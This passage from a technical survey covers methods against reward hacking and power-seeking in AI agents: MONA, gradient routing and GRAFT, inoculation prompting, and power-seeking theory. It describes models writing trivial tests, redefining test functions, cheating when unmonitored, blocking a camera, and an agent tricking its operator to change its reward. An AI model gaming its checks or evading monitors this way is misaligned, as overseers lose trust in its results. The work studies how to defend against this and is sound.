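Unlike screening, the method doesn't need anyone to recognise a hack. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. This score had a tenth of the weight of the score for passing the tests.

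Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.1 for being correct, and the model's program then passes 60% of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are trivial. These pass rates are invented. The table shows the credit the test-writing step receives.

| Tests written | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

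MONA gives the model no reason to prefer trivial tests, which ordinary training reinforces. In all ten runs of ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. In all ten runs of MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, even though its work was scored in the same way and it had tried the multi-step hack during training.

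The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They acknowledge that this could have affected its learning in subtle ways.

### The length of the agent's planning horizon

A third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designer wanted one box in the hole, and the camera ended the episode when it detected one there. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

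An agent trained with MONA didn't learn to block the camera. It began to do so as the researchers extended its horizon, the number of steps ahead for which it could take credit for rewards. But a somewhat longer horizon helped when they added random errors to the approval. An agent with a short horizon often failed at the task, and the longer horizon let it succeed without hacking. Extending the horizon can therefore reduce the risk of failing at the task while increasing the risk of hacking, but the effect isn't always gradual. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which looking one step ahead leads to a total reward of 91 and looking two steps ahead leads to −91.

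The MONA paper proves that, under MONA, an agent can gain only by influencing the immediate result, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Ordinary training also lets it gain by influencing every later situation and reward. An agent trained with MONA therefore gets no credit for collecting access or resources that would be useful later, unless the overseer approves, which makes the method relevant to power-seeking over long horizons. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

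The proof concerns the agent's incentives and doesn't guarantee how it will behave. An agent could stumble on the first part of a hack because that part also brings immediate reward, or it could have learned to hack from other training. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

### Where the approval comes from

The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval in place of the overseer's judgement. The hack returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy.

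Approval is safest when the overseer judges a step by whether it would help them finish the task personally, but this only works for tasks the overseer could do in full. In the main experiments, the approval instead estimated how useful the step would be if the agent carried on. Stronger predictors, such as a prediction market, would allow more ambitious plans but could reintroduce hacks. For example, traders might notice that a summary hints at nationality and predict a high score, which would reward the hint without anyone intending it. In the extreme case, where the overseer plays out the episode and passes back the final reward, the method is equivalent to ordinary training.

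An overseer could read each change the coding agent proposes and judge, before anyone runs the tests, whether it brings the repair closer. A change that made the tests easier to pass later would then earn credit only if the overseer thought it was good work.

### What MONA costs and what it misses

With perfect approval, MONA finds the best policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point on, the agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. But it will usually earn less than an agent with ordinary training, because it can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Their example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that an overseer would probably not have approved, because experts first took it for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant.

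MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. The redefined test function in the Qwen3-4B experiments is another one-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Smaller steps require more judgements, and it may be hard to know how small the steps must be for a very capable agent.

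In 2025, MONA's creators advised against using it on the systems that existed then, because developers could still detect and patch most hacks. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. The break-ins and escapes of 2026 suggest that such cases are no longer hypothetical, although several happened during tests, where changing training credit would have had no direct effect.

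Approval would take less effort to provide if a trained model replaced the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tried this in the grid with the camera, after reproducing the original result. Its best learned overseer led to no hacking, but the agent did what the designer intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These were short pilot runs, and the paper attributes the gap to too little training rather than to hacking. Because the agent seldom completed the task, the result gives little evidence about whether it would hack once it became competent.

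## Sending rewards to separate parts of the model

Screening and MONA withhold credit for a reward. A designer can instead allow the credit and choose which part of the model learns from the reward. Researchers divided learners into separately trained parts long before language models existed, and at first they gave each part its own reward.

### Parts with their own rewards

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes a learner built as a hierarchy of managers. Each manager sets tasks for the one below it, and only the lowest level moves the agent. A manager earns its reward for completing its assigned task, whether or not this helps with the overall goal. If it fails at its task but happens to bring about the overall goal, it gets no reward.

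This rule gives no credit for unauthorised success. If one part of the coding agent were assigned to repair a single function, it would earn nothing for making the tests pass some other way. But something still has to check the repair, so the designer needs a good proxy reward for each small task.

Dayan and Hinton wanted faster learning, not safety. In a 32-by-32 maze, their learner was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first but later found the goal much more quickly. The drawback was that each level had to learn every task it might receive, including useless ones.

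*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent in which several parts influence every action. Each part learns the value of each action from its own reward, and a central component picks the action with the highest total value. This produces the best overall policy if the parts use Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next. It can fail to do so if they use Q-learning, because each part then calculates values as if the agent will next take the action that part rates highest.

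For example, suppose action B gives two parts 6 points each, while action A leads to a choice between 10 points for one part and 10 for the other. B is better, with a total of 12 against 10. But Q-learning values A at 10 for each part, because it assumes the later choice will favour that part. A's total is then 20, so the agent chooses A. Under Sarsa, the two values for A add up to 10, so the agent chooses B.

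Both designs require a separate reward for each part, so they don't help with the coding agent's loophole, where a repair and a cheat produce the same test result. Gradient routing keeps the single reward and sends the updates to separate parts of the model.

### Gradient routing

Training works backwards through a network to calculate how each parameter should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply parts of this calculation by numbers that depend on the training example. Multiplying by zero at some point in the network keeps the example from changing the parameters before that point. This changes what the network learns from the example, but not its answer to it. To remove a skill, the researchers add neurons, route the learning from examples of the skill to them, and delete the neurons after training.

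Cloud and colleagues found that the method's effect can spread beyond the labelled examples. Without this spread, the method would be no better than discarding those examples. In one language model, they routed updates for the word "California" to a single dimension of the model's internal state. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose updates they had not routed.

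The proposed explanation, called absorption, is that training on labelled examples builds useful features in the chosen region. The network then uses those features for related unlabelled examples too, so the rest of it has less to learn from them.

Their reinforcement learning experiment used a five-by-five grid with a diamond in one square and a ghost in another. The designer wanted the agent to go to the diamond. Each of these two squares was under oversight with a fixed probability, such as 10%. If the agent reached one that was not, the training program could record that it had reached one of the two squares, but not which one. The agent's input, however, included which squares were under oversight, much as a coding agent might have information about when a person will read its code.

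One group of agents lost a point for reaching a ghost under oversight and gained a point for any other arrival. They learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to visit nearby ghosts without it.

With gradient routing, the agent earned a point for reaching either square. The policy contained a diamond network, a ghost network and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached a square under oversight, the update changed only the matching network and the gate, which it trained to favour that network. In other episodes, the update changed the whole policy. After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the diamond network. With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%.

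The agent still walked into a ghost if one lay on the shortest path to the diamond, because removing the network that seeks ghosts doesn't create a tendency to avoid them.

Cloud and colleagues also distinguish a capability, such as knowing how to reach a square, from a disposition to use it. Capabilities are hard to separate because good and bad behaviour often share them. The coding agent, for example, uses the same skill to edit a test file as to edit any other file. A disposition to edit tests may be easier to separate, but the rest of the model has trained alongside it and may not behave sensibly once the disposition is removed.

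### Does deletion remove the skill?

A deleted skill might survive elsewhere in the network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million words and word fragments, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish words and word fragments, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

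They also removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained it on biology to see how quickly it returned. Recovery took 350 steps, the same as for a model whose training data had excluded biology and related subjects. When they instead used a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model, recovery took only 50 steps.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters, with removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. As models grew, removing a module put them further behind an ordinary model on that module's subject, while their performance on other subjects stayed only slightly worse.

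These experiments removed knowledge from models trained on fixed text. Shilov and colleagues chose the unlabelled Spanish stories at random, but a monitor for reward hacking tends to miss particular kinds of hack. A model in reinforcement learning also produces its own training data, so it can shift towards the hacks the monitor misses.

### How GRAFT works

Ward and colleagues adapted gradient routing to this harder case in a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). They start with an existing language model, keep its parameters fixed, and add two groups of neurons, one permanent and one removable, to every layer. In Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, the two groups together add about 0.7% more parameters.

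The model attempts the main task with both groups active, and the monitor flags some of the attempts. The model also practises a separate task that it cannot hack, with only the permanent group active. The table shows how strongly each kind of attempt changes each group.

| Attempt | Active groups | Effect on permanent group | Effect on removable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, not flagged | Both | 1 | 1 |
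| Main task, flagged | Both | 0 | 2 |
| Hack-free task | Permanent only | 1 | 0 |

After training, the researchers delete the removable group. They include the hack-free task because every attempt at the main task uses both groups, so the main task alone would never directly test how the model behaves without the removable group.

The 2 in the table doubles a flagged attempt's gradient on the one group of parameters it updates, which keeps the monitor from acting as a mild penalty. An unflagged attempt updates two groups, so if a flagged attempt updated only one at normal strength, the model would learn detectable hacks more slowly than undetectable ones. The usual optimizer would cancel the doubling, because it divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Ward and colleagues therefore calculate that size from the gradients before routing.

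Ward and colleagues also leave flagged attempts out when they calculate the average reward. In the earlier example, the four attempts were an honest solution, an open edit of the tests, a disguised edit and a failure. The open edit is flagged, and the other three attempts update the permanent group. With the ordinary average, those three would get advantages of +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, which add up to −0.58. They found that this imbalance made the final model less stable. Leaving the open edit out of the average gives the three passing attempts +0.77 each and the failure −1.54, so the permanent group's advantages add up to zero.

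GRAFT uses the monitor's verdict to decide which part of the model learns from an attempt, without changing the attempt's reward. As in the earlier table, the open and disguised edits have the same advantage, so the model has no incentive to disguise its hacks.

On this arithmetic, though, the disguised edit still changes the permanent group, so GRAFT should leave some undetected hacking behind.

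### Results with Qwen3-8B

The main test used the arithmetic game Countdown-Code, with the monitor that detects only trivial tests. As in the original study of the game, the model first imitated solutions that included a few hacks, and it was hacking 4.7% of the time when reinforcement learning began.

Without a safeguard, the model used trivial tests in most attempts. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the model became much worse at solving problems honestly than at the start. With a penalty, the model instead removed the check on repeated numbers in about 26% of attempts.

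During GRAFT training, the full model used trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the removable group cut hacking of every kind to 1.6%. Ward and colleagues measured honest solving on a version of the game that offered no way to hack. They report a gain of roughly 16 percentage points over the starting model, but their appendix lists a rise from 60.2% to 79.2%, which is 19 points.

To test whether deleting half of the new neurons was enough by itself, the researchers trained both groups on every attempt and then deleted one group. That model solved about as many problems but still hacked about 22% of the time, so the routing mattered. The hack-free task, a set of ordinary programming problems, mattered less here. Without it, the model solved 77.8% of problems and hacked 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly different.

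The removable group had learned more than the one trick the monitor could detect. Ward and colleagues tested the trained models on programming problems in a similar format, where a model could write the visible test's expected answers into its program. That hack was not possible in Countdown-Code. The starting model hacked these problems 11.5% of the time. The GRAFT model hacked them 39.6% of the time before the deletion and 9.9% after it. The model trained with a penalty hacked about 39% of the time, so its hacking had also spread to a new task.

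However, this generalisation was fragile. In four of five variants whose prompts looked less like the training prompts, even the full GRAFT model hacked about as often as the starting model. Deleting the removable group in those variants lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points, so the group had also learned something useful.

### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, in six simple environments. In one, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" A correct answer earned 1 point. On questions about colour, each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" earned another 0.1. The monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed".

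The model often added "indeed" and "actually" when trained with no safeguard, and consistently added "indeed" when trained with a penalty. Screening had a similar effect across the six environments, leaving high rates of undetectable hacking. Before the deletion, the GRAFT models used both kinds of hack and showed no sign of having learned which ones the monitor could detect. They hacked less after it than the models trained with any other method.

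The small environments lacked a suitable hack-free task, so the researchers had the model practise the main task with only the permanent group active in one attempt out of five, and penalised those attempts when they were flagged. These results therefore reflect both routing and penalties. Without this practice, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the untrained model's in a third.

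Ward and colleagues also tested GRAFT with less sensitive monitors, making the monitor miss detectable hacks at random until it caught only 10% of them. GRAFT always led to less hacking than a penalty with the same monitor, but it often did worse on the intended task.

GRAFT was less robust to a change in which hacks the monitor could detect. In an addition task, the original monitor detected the word "indeed" and missed the other three hack words. With a monitor that detected those three and missed "indeed", the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time. Before training, about four-fifths of the model's hacks had used "indeed", so the swapped monitor missed most of them. GRAFT may need a monitor that catches a reasonable sample of the hacks a model is likely to try.

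### A coding agent trained by imitation

The largest experiment trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recordings of stronger models doing programming tasks over many turns, without reinforcement learning. Half of the recordings contained hacks. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the hacks and routed them to the removable group. The other hacks, about 40% of the training data, updated both groups.

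The test used 99 new tasks with exploitable grading and a prompt that told the model to look for a way to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest recordings each cheated about 30% of the time. Without routing, the rate was about 80%. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on honest recordings.

Zero cheats in 99 tasks is consistent with a true cheating rate of up to about 3%, and the researchers trained only one model with each method. They also note that a model that won't cheat when asked to may be failing to follow instructions, which isn't always desirable. Without the prompt to cheat, most methods produced models that cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the model trained without routing solved more tasks honestly than the GRAFT model.

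### Supplying the bad behaviour during training

Two of the methods that Ward and colleagues compared with GRAFT also make the model misbehave during training and remove the cause afterwards. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. Preventative steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations to push it towards the unwanted behaviour, and stops adding them after training.

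*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that preventative steering pushes the model in a particular direction during training, so the model doesn't have to change its own parameters in that direction to fit the training data. Similarly, a model that cheats because it is prompted to has less need to learn to cheat by default.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to imitate programs that all cheated by returning the expected answer to a visible test. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. The model could still learn the programming language and how to follow instructions from examples of cheating.

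Prompts generally worked better if they made the untrained model misbehave more, though small changes in wording could matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

In Countdown-Code, inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and both led to fewer honest solutions than GRAFT. But when only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures. It also doesn't need a monitor during training, so it would be sensible to try it first.

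Other prompts may bring the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Training with this prompt reduced misbehaviour in standard tests, but the models still misbehaved under some harmless prompts.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of added parameters. They trained the adapter on the unwanted behaviour, froze it while the model learned the intended task, then discarded it. The simplest version created fewer and weaker hidden triggers than inoculation prompting. The method can also handle behaviour that no prompt reliably brings out, such as a skill the model doesn't have yet. GRAFT's removable group plays a similar role but learns during the main training, so the designer doesn't need bad examples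 beforehand.

### Why undetected hacks might disappear

Ward and colleagues propose three explanations for GRAFT's effect on hacks the monitor misses. One is that the model gains little by exploring other hacks once it uses the detected ones. For example, once the full model gets full reward from trivial tests, removing the number check earns nothing extra, so that hack doesn't become more common. This fits the Countdown-Code results, where undetectable hacks never became common.

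The protection depends on undetected hacks staying rare, because a single one can still have a large effect. Suppose 14 of 16 attempts pass with a flagged hack, one passes with an undetected hack and one fails. Ordinary GRPO would give the undetected hack an advantage of 0.26. GRAFT leaves the flagged attempts out of the average, which raises the advantage to 2.07.

Another explanation is inoculation. If the removable group makes all kinds of hack likely, the full model is already likely to produce the hacks that go undetected, so rewarding them changes it less. When a model chooses between actions with separate scores, rewarding an action raises its score in proportion to 1 minus its probability. The score of an action with a probability of 0.9 therefore rises only a ninth as much as that of an action with a probability of 0.1.

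The remaining explanation is absorption. An undetected hack may strengthen features already in the removable group, so a smaller share of the learning goes to the permanent group.

The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Reduced exploration can't explain the results of the imitation experiment, where the training data was fixed, or of the small environments where undetected hacks continued throughout training. GRAFT did better than a fixed inoculation adapter in the imitation experiment, which suggests that a fixed adapter's inoculating effect isn't the full explanation.

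In earlier work on absorption, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the parameters set aside for Spanish than in the other parameters. Ward and colleagues looked for a similar separation in exploratory experiments with their small environments but did not find a strong one.

The design of the added parameters may also matter. GRAFT separated behaviours less well when the researchers used LoRA, a common adapter that adds a correction to an existing table of parameters. Two such corrections to the same table add together, so in the extreme case an unflagged attempt changes both in the same way. Separate neurons have their own inputs and outputs, so the two groups can more easily learn different things.

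### When GRAFT fails

GRAFT can reinforce honest work only if the model sometimes does it. In one version of a sorting task, the model could earn reward by copying the list without sorting it. It learned to copy every list, even where this hack earned no reward, so it stopped producing sorted lists that the reward could reinforce. A penalty did slightly better here because it discouraged copying.

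Training on honest attempts updates both groups, so the removable group may learn part of a useful skill, which is lost when that group is deleted. If what the model learns from detected hacks doesn't generalize to undetected ones, the permanent group can learn the undetected hacks.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments in which penalties would lead to undetected hacking, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. Their reinforcement learning experiments used single-turn tasks and monitors that followed simple rules. They didn't test a language-model judge, which developers are more likely to use. The imitation experiment used longer tasks, but its labels covered a random sample of the hacks, so they didn't consistently miss any particular kind.

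The coding agent would also keep hacking throughout training. Deleting neurons afterwards can't undo damage to a real system, so the limits on its access to files and the network would have to stay in place.

A designer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing. For example, a check that compares the test files before and after each attempt is hard to fool, so it could trigger a penalty. A language-model judge that looks for subtler cheating is easier to fool, so it could control the routing.

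### Routing without labels

GRAFT still needs a monitor that recognises some hacks. Ward and colleagues cite a concurrent blog post from July 2026 that describes an attempt to do without labels from training. The experimenter wrote pairs of programs, one honest and one cheating, and measured the average difference between the model's internal states on the two. The experimenter hoped to use this difference, called a steering vector, to identify cheating attempts and route them.

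In an early test, a steering vector seemed to detect cheating, but a vector made from text about vampires and werewolves worked just as well. The experimenter had added cheating programs written by another model to speed up training, and almost any meaningful vector could separate those from the trained model's own work. When the model produced all the attempts itself, no steering vector detected cheating well enough.

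The experimenter then used the vector only to set the starting values of two adapters, so that one would learn cheating more readily. Deleting that adapter after training cut the cheating rate from 52.9% to 19.5%, a fall of about 63%. But a control with the vector reversed ended at about 22%, so the vector's direction may explain only a small part of the improvement. The result is also much weaker than GRAFT's, though the two experiments used different models and tasks.

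### Restricting the direction of updates

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a preliminary study presented at a 2026 workshop, first trains a model briefly on clean examples and finds the directions in which this changes the model's parameters most. During reinforcement learning, it then keeps only the part of each update that lies along those trusted directions. The method doesn't need examples of hacking or a part of the model to delete.

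If $G$ is the gradient for one table of parameters, the method replaces it with

$$G' = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, u_i \,(u_i^\top G)$$

Here $u_1$ to $u_K$ are the trusted directions. The product $u_i^\top G$ measures how much of the gradient lies along direction $u_i$. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for directions that changed more in the clean training. For example, if the only trusted direction is (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0).

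The idea came from comparing an honest training run with one that turned to hacking. In the honest run, the main direction of change was similar at steps 20 and 80, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the hacking run, the similarity was about 0.2 lower.

The study tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, using maths problems with a loophole. The table gives the true reward, measured with the loophole closed.

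| Training | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Two methods for smoothing training also ended at zero. With one trusted direction, the model had not turned fully to hacking after 400 steps. Using five or ten gave the model more freedom to learn but weakened the protection against hacking.

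The study did not compare trusted directions with the same number of random ones, so some of the benefit may come from restricting the updates so tightly, regardless of which directions are allowed. The method also assumes that hacking requires changes that honest work doesn't. The coding agent uses many of the same skills to edit its tests as to repair a program, so some of the updates that teach it to cheat may lie along the trusted directions. The updates for an honest skill that the clean examples don't cover may lie outside those directions, which would make the skill hard to learn.

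## Checking whether the limits reduce power-seeking

Most of the experiments so far measured a particular hack, such as overwriting the tests. A limit can stop that hack and still leave the agent with reasons to collect access and resources. For example, even a coding agent that can't edit its tests could use an administrator's password for many other tasks. The theory of power-seeking offers a rough way to estimate how much a limit weakens these reasons, and a few experiments have measured power-seeking directly.

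### Why the best policy often keeps options open

Writers on AI risk had long argued that an agent with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and gather resources. Critics replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave an argument for such behaviour that depends only on the structure of the environment.

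The power of a situation is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards. Suppose each situation's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one situation, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two situations and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

Now suppose an agent can go left or right, and the options on the right include a copy of those on the left. If a reward makes left better, swapping the values on the left with those of the matching situations on the right makes right better. Every reward that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so at least as many arrangements of the values favour right as favour left. This is the sense in which "most" rewards in the paper favour keeping options open. It doesn't imply that a designer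 is likely to choose one of those rewards.

Models of an environment often represent shutdown as a single situation that the agent can't leave, so policies that earn the highest long-run average reward tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run possibilities. For most rewards, the best policy avoids immediate death, even though most of those rewards don't resemble the game's score.

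The proofs assume that there are finitely many situations, that the agent fully observes its situation and follows the best possible policy, and that the sets of options match exactly. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they note that gaining power sometimes diverts an agent from what it is rewarded for.

### An example with four outcomes

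Suppose the coding agent chooses between two actions. In action L, the agent uses only the access it was given, which leads to one outcome. In action R, the agent obtains an administrator key, which lets it bring about any one of three outcomes. Each outcome's value under the agent's goal is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the outcome with the highest value.

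Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so R is the best action with probability 3/4. The highest of $m$ such draws averages $m/(m+1)$, so the expected value of the best outcome is 4/5. If a limit leaves $n$ outcomes under R, then

$$P(\text{R is best}) = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \text{expected best value} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

| Limit | Outcomes under L | Outcomes under R | Probability that R is best | Expected best value |
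|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| One outcome of R blocked | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Two outcomes of R blocked | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| R blocked altogether | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| L blocked | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

The same calculation measures both safety and the expected value lost, because the outcomes that make the key attractive also make it useful. Blocking two of them lowers the expected value by 0.13 and leaves the agent as likely to prefer L as R. Blocking the last one lowers it by another 0.17. Which outcomes are blocked also matters. Blocking L lowers the expected value by as much as blocking one outcome of R, but it makes the agent certain to choose R.

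The last column averages over goals the agent might have, so it measures a loss to the designer only if those goals resemble tasks the designer wants done. If an outcome is valuable under R only because it fools the grader, blocking it does not reduce performance on the true objective.

Four different values can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of them put the highest value under R. The probability is therefore 3/4 whenever all 24 arrangements are equally likely, even if the values aren't drawn uniformly. The arrangements are no longer equally likely if, for example, training has made the agent value honest work, so that L's outcome is worth between 0.5 and 1 while R's outcomes still range from 0 to 1. The probability that R is best then falls to 53%, and blocking two of R's outcomes lowers it to 25%.

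### Trained models and learned goals

Real training rarely finds the best possible policy, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of an optimal policy with a weaker one. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choices from one set of options to another. Many procedures meet this condition, including some far from optimal. In the example, even an agent that picks one of the four outcomes at random takes R three times in four.

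Training shapes a model's goals, so they aren't random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, allow for this by considering only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. An agent could learn to seek either the coin or the end of the level, and it would behave the same way in training.

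Training also doesn't constrain the value of situations the agent never visited, so those values can be swapped without changing how well a goal fits the training. Suppose the agent enters an unfamiliar area where it can either shut down or reach $n$ situations that it can keep returning to. Krakovna and Kramar prove that at least $n$ times as many of the remaining goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. With $n = 3$, the ratio is at least 3 to 1, which matches the 3/4 in the example.

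The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that all the goals that fit its training are equally likely, that no situation has a negative value, and that later rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones. It also assumes that the agent can't return from the unfamiliar area to anything it saw in training.

If a mask or shield keeps the coding agent away from administrator keys throughout training, the situations it could reach with a key stay unfamiliar. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, training then does nothing to make the agent's goals in those situations safer, and the counting argument applies in full once someone removes the limit.

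Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting situations. He imagines replacing the single shutdown situation with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless situations, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it. Either this is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland about the same and we learn little from counting its situations.

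The same problem arises in the four-outcome example. If we split L's outcome into five that hardly differ and treat them as independent, the probability that R is best falls from 3/4 to 3/8, though the agent's real choices are the same. A designer therefore has to count only outcomes whose values can differ substantially, which requires some knowledge of what the agent might want.

Thorstad also doubts that a trained agent could easily have had a rearranged version of its values. If someone would help an old lady across the street, it isn't just luck that they don't prefer to rob her, however many ways there are to harm her. And although money helps with most goals, it doesn't follow that most people would rob a bank. He argues that to support fears of a catastrophe, the theory would have to show that agents want enough power to disempower humanity and care too little about the consequences.

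Other recent work reaches similarly limited conclusions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usefulness of self-preservation doesn't support predictions of catastrophe without substantial further assumptions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for many goals, but points out that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power. It argues that the theory probably predicts more when an agent has a chance of gaining near-absolute power.

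These objections weaken the forecast of catastrophe more than they affect the designer's narrower question of whether the limits reduce power-seeking, because removing things that a key would make possible still removes reasons to want the key. But the objections do mean that we shouldn't read 0.75 or 0.50 as the chance that a real model will seek power.

### Removing the benefit of one kind of influence

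A designer can also leave the outcomes available but ensure the agent gains nothing by influencing a particular part of the environment. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls such a part delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example.

Their method uses a diagram with arrows from the agent's action to whatever it affects, and from there to the reward. The agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from the action through that thing to the reward. To cut the path, the training program scores the action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action:

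$$\text{ordinary score: } U(a, Z_a) \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific score: } U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, $a$ is the action being evaluated and $\bar a$ is the default action. $Z_a$ and $Z_{\bar a}$ are the states of the delicate part that would follow from each action.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the long route.

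The agent still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. When Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting randomly at each step, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short route. Its average reward rose to 1.43.

For the coding agent, the designer could treat access rights as delicate and score every attempt as if the agent had kept its original access. Obtaining a key would then earn no extra reward. Restoring the test files before scoring has much the same effect for changes to the tests.

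The proof assumes that the designer has drawn the diagram correctly and that the state substituted for the delicate part doesn't depend on the agent's action. When effects extend over several steps, the designer can't get the path-specific score from experiments alone and needs a simulator or further assumptions. Deciding which parts of the environment are delicate is partly an ethical choice.

An agent with no incentive to influence something may still affect it by accident. For example, a coding agent with nothing to gain from a password could publish it by mistake. The outcome is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in the topics it showed them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate made them change more slowly, with no meaningful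 loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But the preferences drifted even when the system chose topics at random.

### Sealing each episode in a room

While MONA withholds credit for later steps within a task, a boxed myopic agent gets credit for the whole episode and nothing beyond it. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) imagine running such an agent on a computer in a sealed room. The agent prints text on a screen, and a human operator in the room types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

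The agent chooses its actions only to increase the current episode's reward. Its actions can affect the outside world only after the door opens, when that reward is already fixed, so power outside the room is useless to it. Power inside the room could still help it, for example by letting it persuade the operator that a wrong answer is right.

The room isn't enough by itself, because the agent has to learn how its world works and could get this wrong. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits past experience as well as the truth does. The agent could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that changes the number later.

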